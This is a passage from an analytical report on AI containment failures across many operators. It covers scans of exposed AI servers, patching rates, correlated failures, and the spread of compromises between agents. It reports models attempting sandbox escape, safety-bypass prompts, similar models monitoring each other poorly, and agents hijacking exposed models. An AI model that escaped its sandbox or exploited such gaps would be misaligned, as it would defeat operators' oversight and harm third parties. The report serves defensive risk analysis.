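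The comparison is less clear for total harm. With seven mistakes or workarounds for each malicious breach, malicious breaches would cause more total harm if they were, on average, more than seven times as damaging. Verizon does not give average costs for the two groups, but a single very large loss can change which group causes more harm. The low estimate for Coinbase, $180 million, equals about $80,000 for each of the 2,200 mistakes and workarounds. In 2014 an insider at Doel-4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, drained the lubricant from its turbine and caused about $200 million in damage. Investigators could not identify the insider. Malicious insiders are also harder to detect than many mistakes because their access is legitimate, so the true ratio may be lower than seven to one.

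When an insider opens a barrier by mistake or for convenience, a model still has to cross it, and somebody may stop the model in time. A malicious insider can open the barrier, tell the model to cross it and disable the monitoring. Suppose insiders open seven barriers by mistake or for convenience for every one they open maliciously, and every malicious opening leads to an unchecked failure. Sabotage would then cause most unchecked failures if fewer than one in seven of the other openings led to one. Some of the crossing rates in AISI's and Anthropic's tests are below one in seven, and others are above it.

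Sabotage also matters more where other defences are strong. Insiders of every kind were involved in only 12% of the breaches Verizon studied, but Bunn and Sagan report that nearly all known nuclear thefts and sabotage incidents appear to have involved them. Outsiders find it hard to get into a nuclear plant, so more of the remaining risk comes from people who already have access. The same would probably happen at an AI operator that closed its network and fixed its mistakes.

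Some of that remaining risk is preventable. In one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cyber-sabotage cases followed a bad event at work, and colleagues already saw more than half of the perpetrators as disgruntled. These figures describe only saboteurs, and most disgruntled employees presumably never sabotage anything. Still, they give managers a reason to deal with complaints early and to review an employee's access when a dispute begins.

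## How unevenly operators secure their AI systems

In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000, the weak operators accounted for most of the risk because their failure rate was 1,000 times everyone else's. Internet scans give some evidence of how much real operators differ. A scanning company sends a short request to every public internet address, then records which ones answer, what software they run and often which version.

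### What three scans found

Censys (2026), which sells scanning data and tools for finding exposed systems, reports that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the underlying counts as 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. The most common product, with 113,926 servers, was n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the credentials for those services.

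Many exposed n8n servers run old software. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and that 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw (rated 9 or higher out of 10). Even if every server with an unreadable version were up to date, the share of all servers with such a flaw would still be 68%. The median server was 103 releases behind, which is about four months because n8n publishes almost one release a day.

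Wiz, a cloud security company, tested whether outsiders could get into public installations of LiteLLM, a gateway that sits between a company's applications and the AI models it pays for. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, found that 9.6% of 3,074 public gateways accepted the example administrator key or required no key at all. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 191 of the 294 open gateways had no key set, and the other 103 still had the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide, which tells operators to replace it before any real use. An administrator can read the company's keys for every model provider, along with every prompt and reply.

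Rapid7, which also sells security software, scanned servers running Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own hardware, for signs that strangers had already accessed them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 4,209 of 7,675 open servers, or 55%, showed such signs on 10 November. Anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can add a model, which then appears in the server's model list. On 3,091 servers, strangers had left entries that seemed to serve only as markers. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to sensitive files, such as password files, though this doesn't prove that anyone obtained them. Some markers from June were still there in November, so their operators had either not checked the list for five months or ignored what they saw.

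All three companies sell protection against the problems they found, which gives them a reason to lead with alarming numbers, but they also published facts that weaken their headlines. Censys warns that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. Wiz found more than 85,000 gateways in a second scan in August but did not update its figure, because it concluded that most were test systems or decoys that researchers use to study attackers. An earlier preview of the Censys report supports that decision. It found that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers had roughly doubled in nine months (Censys, 2026), whereas Wiz's two scans would imply a 28-fold increase in six months.

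### What a scan can and cannot show

On 31 January 2026, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run themselves. Most still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything.

This also helps explain a figure that seems to contradict Wiz's. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Mysterium VPN scan that found only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI systems had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server itself enforces. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because many programs check a token or key themselves. Wiz tested directly whether gateways blocked unauthorized access, and about 90% did.

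Contact from strangers doesn't prove serious misuse. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy AI servers that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information about the servers, such as which models they had, and only 6% of the visiting addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate something.

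The totals also depend heavily on method. For Ollama servers, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 open instances, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found slightly more, and TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports 23 times as many as Rapid7. Counting every address seen over many months will give a far larger total than counting on a single day. Even repeating the same search can mislead. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) found more than 25,000 servers with a query that had returned 1,139 seven months earlier, and attributes part of the increase to better indexing by the search engine.

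Growth rates may be more reliable than totals. Censys reported 294,000 exposed addresses in its preview and 267,915 in its final report, but growth was just over 60% in both. If the total number of AI deployments grew by more than 63% over the same period, the exposed share fell, so this growth doesn't show that operators are becoming more careless.

Nobody knows that total, because scans miss deployments that operators have hidden properly. Any percentage from a scan therefore describes only operators who left something visible, and the hidden deployments are probably safer on average. If Wiz's 3,074 gateways were a tenth of all LiteLLM gateways and none of the hidden ones were open to the internet, about 1% of the total would be open. If they were a hundredth, it would be about 0.1%. Some hidden gateways probably use the example key too. A stranger can't reach those, but an AI agent inside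 the same network might be able to.

Counting addresses is also a poor way to count operators, because one company may run 50 servers and a hobbyist may rent one for a weekend. LeakIX argues that the Ollama servers it found are not hobby projects, since many are on commercial cloud networks, but hobbyists can rent cloud servers too, and the four largest networks it lists host only about a third of the servers it found.

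Internet scans can show whether an outsider could give instructions to a model, but not which outside systems the model could reach. This is their biggest gap for containment. An operator with a secure login page might still let its agent contact any address on the internet. Anthropic's test environments would probably have looked fine in a scan even though the models inside them had open internet access.

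### Which figures could enter an estimate of p

This report earlier divided the failure rate into the chance that a barrier is open, the chance that the model crosses it, and the chance that nobody stops the model. Scans can help only with the first of these, and only for some operators.

| Finding | Could it enter an estimate of p? |
|---|---|
| 267,915 addresses with exposed AI software | No, because there is no total to divide it by |
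| 63% growth in nine months | No, because the whole fleet may have grown faster |
| 76% of n8n servers on a critically flawed release | Only as an upper limit on how many exposed n8n servers an attacker could enter through those flaws |
| 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open | Yes, as the chance of an open barrier at an exposed gateway |
| 4,209 of 7,675 Ollama servers with signs of strangers | Partly, as the chance that strangers reach an open server over an unknown period |

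The Wiz figure is the most useful because Wiz tested the barrier itself and reported how many gateways it tested. The figure's sampling error is about one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is whether exposed LiteLLM gateways resemble other deployments in the fleet.

We can't convert Rapid7's 55% figure to a yearly rate without knowing how long the servers had been open. If strangers leave signs on open servers at a steady rate, 55% would imply an 80% chance per year if every server had been open for six months, but 33% if every server had been open for two years. The figure could also be too low, because visitors can delete what they added, and operators who noticed an intruder may have closed their servers, removing them from the count.

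Neither result measures the rate of containment failure. A stranger who adds an entry to a list has got past the operator's barrier, but the model hasn't yet done anything. The breach becomes a containment failure if the stranger then uses the model to attack someone else. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports a case in which attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

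### How quickly operators fix known flaws

Censys also tracked four business products from January 2024 to May 2026. They are not AI software, but they show how operators behave over a longer period than most AI tools have existed. Each month, 5% to 9% of the exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, moved to a newer version, and news of security flaws made little difference. A median of 1.9% of servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded each month until its users learned of a critical flaw, when the rate rose to 38.4%.

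The table converts these rates into the time half of the servers would take to upgrade, if all had the same chance of upgrading each month.

| Product | Servers upgrading each month | Time for half to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo, before the flaw became public | 1.9% | 36 months |
| Jenkins, low end | 5% | 14 months |
| Jenkins, high end | 9% | 7 months |
| Cleo, after the flaw became public | 38.4% | 6 weeks |

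Servers clearly do not all have the same chance of being upgraded. By January 2025, after a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had upgraded. In all four products, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in 28 months. If 7% of the remaining old servers had been upgraded each month, only 13% of those that started on an old version would still have been on one at the end. However, a group that began at 2% of all servers would shrink by only one point if it lost half its members. Pogorelec thinks the servers on the oldest versions are probably abandoned.

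Upgrading a system doesn't take it off the internet. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that neither news of flaws nor hacking campaigns have done much to reduce the amount of important infrastructure that operators leave online.

Slow patching leaves a system more exposed when new flaws are disclosed often. Researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in n8n in about nine months, so an operator four months behind would lack the fixes for roughly 35 of them. Most would probably not be critical, but an attacker needs only one that works. An operator that updated every week would typically lack the fixes for one or two.

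### How much the choice of model matters

Operators also choose which model to run, which affects how likely it is to cross an open barrier. In Anthropic's sandbox simulation, Mythos 5 tried to leave the sandbox in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

A model's rank on one kind of misbehaviour may not hold for another. Claude Sonnet 5 caused severe harm least often in Anthropic's hacking exercise, but two other models did better in the sandbox. Comparing developers is harder still. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a much smaller share of its AISI runs than Mythos 5 did, but the two models had only ten failed runs between them.

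### Poor security and a poorly behaved model

Operators with weak security may also run worse models. An operator with little money may choose a cheaper model and have no security staff. An operator that hasn't updated its gateway in a year may not have updated its model either, and so would miss any improvement in newer models.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, notes that these servers lack the central monitoring of hosted services, so no developer is watching the traffic when an operator configures one badly.

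Some evidence points the other way. In *Ollama Drama*, about three quarters of the running models were smaller than 5 gigabytes, and models that small are usually much less capable. Even if they behave badly, they may be unable to escape a sandbox or break into anything. Skilled operators tend to use the strongest models and give them more to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more security expertise than most companies, and both had serious incidents in 2026. No scan has measured both security and model behaviour for the same operators, so even the direction of the link between them is uncertain.

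The link could greatly change the fleet's risk. Suppose 10% of operators have an open barrier, and 10% use a model that crosses open barriers in 50% of runs, while everyone else's model does so in 1%.

| Who uses the worse model | Share of all runs with a crossing, if operators do equal numbers of runs |
|---|---|
| Only operators with closed barriers | 0.10% |
| A random tenth of operators | 0.59% |
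| Exactly the operators with open barriers | 5.00% |

A survey that measured barriers and models separately would produce the same two averages in all three cases, even though the highest result is 50 times the lowest.

### Why weak operators stay weak

Censys says many organisations may be unaware of the AI tools running on their networks, because coding assistants let employees set up software in an afternoon, often with loose settings. In *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026), Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, says companies were already struggling to keep track of their software before employees began building their own AI applications.

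Default settings can leave an operator's mistake uncorrected. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it does not require a login. Its documentation includes an example for running it in Docker, a common way to package software, that opens it to other machines. An operator who copies the example may not realize this. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as failing to set an administrator key. The policy is defensible because the setup guide warns operators, but it makes the people least likely to notice these mistakes responsible for catching them.

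Other operators know about the risk but have little reason to spend money on it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each landowner builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The lowest wall determines whether the whole island floods, so every landowner's safety depends on the least careful one.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied this idea to computer systems and compared three cases. Each party chooses how much effort to make by weighing its own benefit against its own cost.

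| Case | What protection depends on | Who determines the result | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's effort added together | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs, while others rely on it | Finding flaws in shared agent software |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | The party with the least to gain relative to its costs | Keeping a model's weights secret when many companies hold copies |
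| Best shot | The largest single effort | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs | Writing a fix that everyone can install |

Varian found that adding more parties makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable when it depends on the least careful party, because each newcomer could be less careful than all the others.

An AI fleet doesn't fit any of these cases exactly. Its expected number of failures is a sum, as in the total-effort case, but a careful operator can't offset a careless one's failures, because no operator's failure rate can go below zero. When a single failure would cause irreversible harm to everyone, the fleet comes close to the weakest-link case, especially if attackers look for the weakest operators.

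In Hirshleifer's island example, the owner with the lowest wall gets flooded too, and so has a reason to build it higher. An AI operator may escape most of the damage it causes, which would weaken its incentive to improve security.

Suppose a careful operator has a 0.1% chance of a containment failure each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. A failure at the careless operator costs $1 million, because its agent breaks into the careful operator's systems. The careless operator pays $50,000 of this and the careful one pays the other $950,000. The careless operator could reduce its failure rate to 1% for $20,000 a year.

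| | Expected saving each year |
|---|---|
| Careless operator (4% of $50,000) | $2,000 |
| Careful operator (4% of $950,000) | $38,000 |
| Both together | $40,000 |

The improvement costs $20,000 and saves $40,000 overall, but the careless operator would save only $2,000. It would have a financial reason to improve only if it bore at least half of the loss. The careful operator can't solve the problem by improving its own containment further. If its failures also cost $1 million, eliminating them would save only $1,000 a year.

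The careful operator would come out $18,000 ahead if it paid for the other's improvements. Two operators who know each other might well make that deal. Among thousands of operators, a future victim usually doesn't know which one will harm it, and each potential victim would prefer that someone else paid.

Real operators do bear some of the loss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that attackers who hijack access to AI models have left victims with cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the careless operator also faced a $300,000 bill after each failure, its expected saving would rise from $2,000 to $14,000 a year, which is still less than the $20,000 cost.

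Interviews with developers suggest that companies do think about risk in roughly this way. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. The developers prioritized risks to the product or business, such as poor performance or losing users, over harm to society or users' privacy. They were more hesitant about safeguards that delayed development, made the product less valuable or seemed to be someone else's responsibility.

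All 35 developers worked for IBM, so developers elsewhere may have different priorities. But even though IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, which many small operators lack, its developers had no mature controls for these risks. The safeguards they used often worked by limiting the agent's freedom or simplifying its goals, which also made it less useful.

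## When failures share a cause, are sought out or spread

Many operators run the same models and software, attackers choose whom to attack, and a hijacked agent at one company can send instructions to agents at another. The fleet calculations so far left out these effects and treated each operator's failures as separate accidents.

### One cause, many failures

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several deployments fail because of one shared fault, supplier, model or attack. The misconfigured test environments that let two developers' models reach the internet were a small example. Nuclear engineers have studied the problem for decades, because backup equipment is useless if the same fault disables all of it. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

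The simplest model attributes a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failure rate to a shared cause and the rest to independent faults. Its main assumption, according to PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model*, is that every unit in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs.

For N operators with failure rate p, the fleet gets through a year without a failure only if the shared cause does not occur and no operator fails on its own:

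chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^N

The table applies this to 10,000 operators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year.

| β | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 10,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

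The expected number of failures per year is the sum of the operators' individual rates, so it doesn't depend on whether failures coincide. It also equals the chance of at least one failure in a year multiplied by the average number of failures in years that have any. A shared cause raises that average, so it must lower the chance of at least one failure. With β at 0.1, that chance falls slightly, but the standard deviation of the yearly count rises from 1 to about 32.

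If a single failure would be a catastrophe, only the chance of at least one matters, and a shared cause lowers that chance as long as each deployment's failure probability p stays the same. But a flaw in software that everybody uses will often add to the failures operators already have, raising both the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one.

### When too many failures arrive at once

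Shared causes do the most damage when someone has limited capacity to respond, such as a team that repairs hacked systems or an insurer that pays for the losses. An insurer that covers all 10,000 operators, pays $1 million per failure and holds $10 million in reserve would expect to pay $1 million a year. If failures are independent, claims would exceed the reserve about once in 100 million years. With β at 0.1, they would do so about once in 100,000 years, and the insurer would owe $10 billion.

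Insurers call this *accumulation risk*, the risk that one event leads to many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways it could arise with AI agents. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. A court ruling could also make thousands of operators liable for the same behaviour at once.

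A developer can also change its model's behaviour for everyone in one step. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. This wasn't a containment failure, but an update that made a model more willing to get around restrictions would spread in the same way.

For now, insurers stay solvent by excluding some shared events, such as large outages at model providers, and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. This leaves operators to bear much of the cost of the largest shared failures.

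Nobody could estimate β by waiting for mass failures. In the example with β at 0.1, the fleet would have 0.9 independent failures a year and one mass failure every 100,000 years, so its records would be almost identical to those of a fleet with no shared cause. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

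When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also raises its estimate of the chance that the backup components will fail from the same cause. It reports that this adjustment often accounts for much of a deficiency's seriousness. An AI operator that finds an open barrier in a supplier's product could likewise treat it as evidence that every other customer of that supplier may have the same fault.

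### Why a larger fleet does not average out a shared shock

The beta-factor model counts failures, but losses also vary in size. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general result about the average harm per agent. They assume that the harm from agent k is

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k

Here J is a shared shock, which equals M with probability p_s and zero otherwise. The weight a_k measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and ξ_k is the agent's own harm. The ξ_k are independent of each other and of J, and have the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance. The average weight approaches 1 as the fleet grows.

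The theorem concerns expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. Call that share t. If the shock is no more common than t, then as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm approaches

M × p_s / t + μ

By the law of large numbers, the agents' own harms average out to μ, but the shock remains because it is the same for every agent. All the years with a shock fall within the worst share t of years, where they make up a fraction p_s / t.

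Suppose each agent causes an average of 1 unit of harm in an ordinary year and 100 more in a shared shock, which comes once in 1,000 years. The long-run average is 1.1 units per agent per year. One in ten of the worst 1% of years has a shock, so the average across those years is 11 units per agent, and adding agents can't bring it lower. Without the shock, that average would approach 1 as agents were added.

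The result depends on the assumption about weights. If each new operator used software unrelated to everyone else's, the average weight would shrink as the fleet grew, and so would the effect of the shock. The theorem therefore applies to a fleet that keeps adding customers of the same few suppliers, which roughly matches the market that Trout and colleagues describe. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a shock. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers throughout and leave estimating the real ones as an open problem.

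### Programs written separately still fail together

If operators used different models and programs, one flaw shouldn't affect them all. Software engineers proposed a similar defence in the 1970s, in which several teams would write the same program and the versions would vote on each answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. All 27 passed 200 trial cases, then ran on a million random ones.

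Six of the programs never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The overlap was very uneven. One program from California failed 97 times, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of those cases. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any Virginia program. A single β can't describe this pattern. No case made all 27 programs fail, though the beta-factor model would require a shared cause to do so. Real shared causes may be more likely to affect groups of various sizes.

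Some of the shared errors came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. Several others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem without copying one another.

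Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry, which appeared in programs from several companies' agents and in all three languages.

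Voting still helped: single programs failed 387 times on average, and voting groups of three failed 131 times. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one terrible program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it. A group can easily outvote one bad program, but voting can't correct an error that most of the group's programs share. About a third of the groups still failed, nearly always on a little over 400 cases.

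### How similar language models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so agreement on wrong answers may stay above chance as models improve.

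In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

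In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so operators who give one model different instructions probably gain little variety. The best pair of models did not beat the best single model.

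Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones the problem allowed. Containment failures may overlap in a similar way, since several known ones began in unusual situations, such as when a task had no legitimate solution.

Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how surprising these overlaps are depends on what "independent" means. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If every question is equally hard, they should both be wrong on 4% of them. But if each model has a 2% error rate on half the questions and 38% on the other half, they will both be wrong on about 7% overall, even if the models have nothing in common.

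Failures can coincide because the models share a defect or because the situation is hard for every model. This distinction hardly matters for counting failures, but it matters a great deal for preventing them, because switching to a different model helps only in the first case.

None of these experiments measured containment failures. A model that gives the wrong answer about Colombian law hasn't crossed any boundary, and models that make similar factual mistakes could still differ in how readily they break rules. In Anthropic's simulations, models from the same company behaved very differently when they reached the limits of a sandbox. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that β is zero, but they can't be used to estimate it.

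### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack can also create a shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had similar structures. An attacker could therefore practise unnoticed on a copy of a public model, then use the successful inputs against a hosted one.

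Similar models may also be poor at monitoring each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If an operator uses one model to monitor another from the same family, the monitor may accept the same reasoning that misled the agent, so a shared weakness would defeat both a barrier and the check on it.

Trout and colleagues list further examples, including prompts that bypass the safety training of many models and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a near-universal standard for connecting agents to tools. A flaw in the protocol would affect even operators who had carefully chosen different models. So far, attacks that could hit nearly all agents at once have appeared only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

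### Attackers look for the weakest operator

Accidents happen to operators in proportion to their failure rates, but an attacker can search for the easiest target. When Wiz tested public LiteLLM gateways, 9.6% were open to anyone. However secure the other 90% were, an attacker who tried such gateways at random would need about ten attempts on average to find an open one, and would have a 99% chance of finding one within 50.

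This applies to an attacker who will accept any victim, such as a criminal who wants free use of somebody's model or a computer from which to attack others. An attacker who wants a particular company's data still has to get past that company's defences, or those of a supplier the company trusts.

When attackers search for weak operators, securing some of those operators may not reduce the number of failures. With accidents, securing half of the weak operators halves the number of failures they cause. But suppose an attacker has time to exploit 50 gateways a month and can choose from the 294 that Wiz found open. If half of their operators set a proper key, 147 open gateways remain, and the attacker still exploits 50 a month. The number of victims starts to fall only when fewer than 50 open gateways are left.

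Popular software gives attackers more reason to search for flaws. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model becomes an attractive target when the reward for an attack grows with the number of users but the cost of developing it does not. For example, if it costs $500,000 to find and exploit a flaw and each victim is worth $1,000, the attack is profitable only against products with more than 500 vulnerable users. One with 10,000 would bring in $10 million.

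AI could reduce that cost. Trout and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. If the cost in the example fell to $50,000, products with only 50 users would be worth attacking, so operators could no longer rely on obscurity. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but someone still has to install the fixes.

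### When one failure causes others

A hijacked agent might send a malicious instruction to another company's agent, or publish a software package that others install. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. For example, reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. Spread doesn't change the chance of at least one failure, because an initial failure still has to start the chain. But it does increase the expected number of failures, unlike a shared cause with the same p.

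If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of new victims. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result about random networks to calculate how far it would go. They assume that any two agents are equally likely to be connected, and that a compromise crosses each connection independently with the same probability. R is then the average number of connections multiplied by that probability. When R is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a fraction S of the fleet, where S solves

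S = 1 − e^(−RS)

S is also the chance that a single initial failure leads to a large outbreak at all.

| R | Chance of a large outbreak | Share of the fleet it reaches | Share if the fleet is split into ten isolated segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 8.0% |

The last column assumes that agents have as many connections within their segment as they used to have across the whole fleet. If the split removed nine out of ten connections, R would fall to a tenth, and even the last row would be safe. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in all ten segments can compromise the same share of the fleet as before the split. The model also understates the risk in one way, because real networks have hubs, such as a popular tool that thousands of agents use. A compromise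 that reaches a hub can spread widely even if most agents have few connections.

Agents can also affect each other through persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee warn that isolating the technical connections will not contain an outbreak if messages between agents can spread it on their own. Two channels that are each too weak to sustain an outbreak can sustain one together. If each compromised agent infects 0.6 others through software flaws and 0.6 through persuasive messages, R is about 1.2.

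They also consider agents that imitate each other. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the fleet's harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), the same formula as for spread. If λ stays constant, imitation makes a large fleet's harm greater but no less predictable. The danger comes from agents that imitate each other more under stress. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5 for the whole fleet at once, even if the agents have no software in common.

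The message board at OpenAI and the accounts that AISI's agents left for later ones were early forms of spread, but mostly between agents of the same organisation. Trout and colleagues report that self-spreading attacks between agents exist only as demonstrations, so R between operators is probably well below 1 today. It could rise as agents from different companies interact more often.

If a failure spreads, there may be no one able to stop it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that controls every agent can cut the connections between them within minutes, but an operator on the open internet can disconnect only its own.

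### What varied software and fast patching can do

Trout and colleagues give several reasons to expect that correlated failures will stay manageable. Model providers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies replace large parts of their AI software every few months, which removes old flaws. However, a backup model helps mainly with outages, because it can restore a service but can't undo what an agent has already done.

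A shared failure is smaller when operators use a variety of products. If the 10,000 operators are divided equally among several unrelated products, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fault that affects all its users, a single fault affects only that product's share of the operators.

| Products | Chance of a mass failure each year | Operators it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
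| 3 | 3 in 100,000 | About 3,300 |
| 10 | 10 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Splitting deployments among different products makes mass failures smaller but more frequent. With ten products, an insurer with $1 billion in reserve could avoid bankruptcy by paying for 1,000 failures at $1 million each. An insurer with $10 million would go bankrupt ten times as often, because it couldn't cover even the smaller mass failures. Using different products therefore helps only if someone can cope with the smaller events, or if the damage grows faster than the number of victims.

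Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. They discuss decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so their argument doesn't transfer directly to containment. But moving a fleet from one excellent product to ten mediocre ones would also raise p, and an attacker who needs only one victim could target a deployment running the worst of the ten.

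Variety is most useful against spread. If an attack has an R of 1.5 in a uniform fleet and works on only one of two equally common products, half of its attempts reach agents it can't infect, and R falls to 0.75. But if the attack succeeds against the other product 40% as often, R falls only to 1.05, which is still enough for an outbreak. The evidence on similar errors and transferable attacks matters because two products with the same weaknesses give little protection.

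Fast patching works against all three problems. It leaves less time for a shared flaw to cause harm, leaves attackers fewer targets and shortens the period in which each victim can infect others. Suppose a compromised deployment infects 0.3 others a day. R is 1.5 if its operator takes five days to fix it, but 0.6 if the operator takes two. With R at 0.6, one initial failure leads to an average of 2.5 in total.

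The difficulty is getting everyone to patch. A developer that hosts a model can correct it for all customers at once, although a faulty correction would also reach all of them. When operators run the software themselves, each has to install the fix, and the typical exposed n8n server was about four months out of date. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, so the operators slowest to patch can be in more danger after the fix appears than before.

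## What a guarantee for the whole fleet would require

A *fleet-level guarantee* is a claim, supported by evidence, that the chance, number or severity of containment failures across all operators will stay below some limit. No operator can give one alone, because even a perfect operator controls only its own share of the risk. "Guarantee" could mean any of four promises, which need very different evidence.

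### Four possible promises

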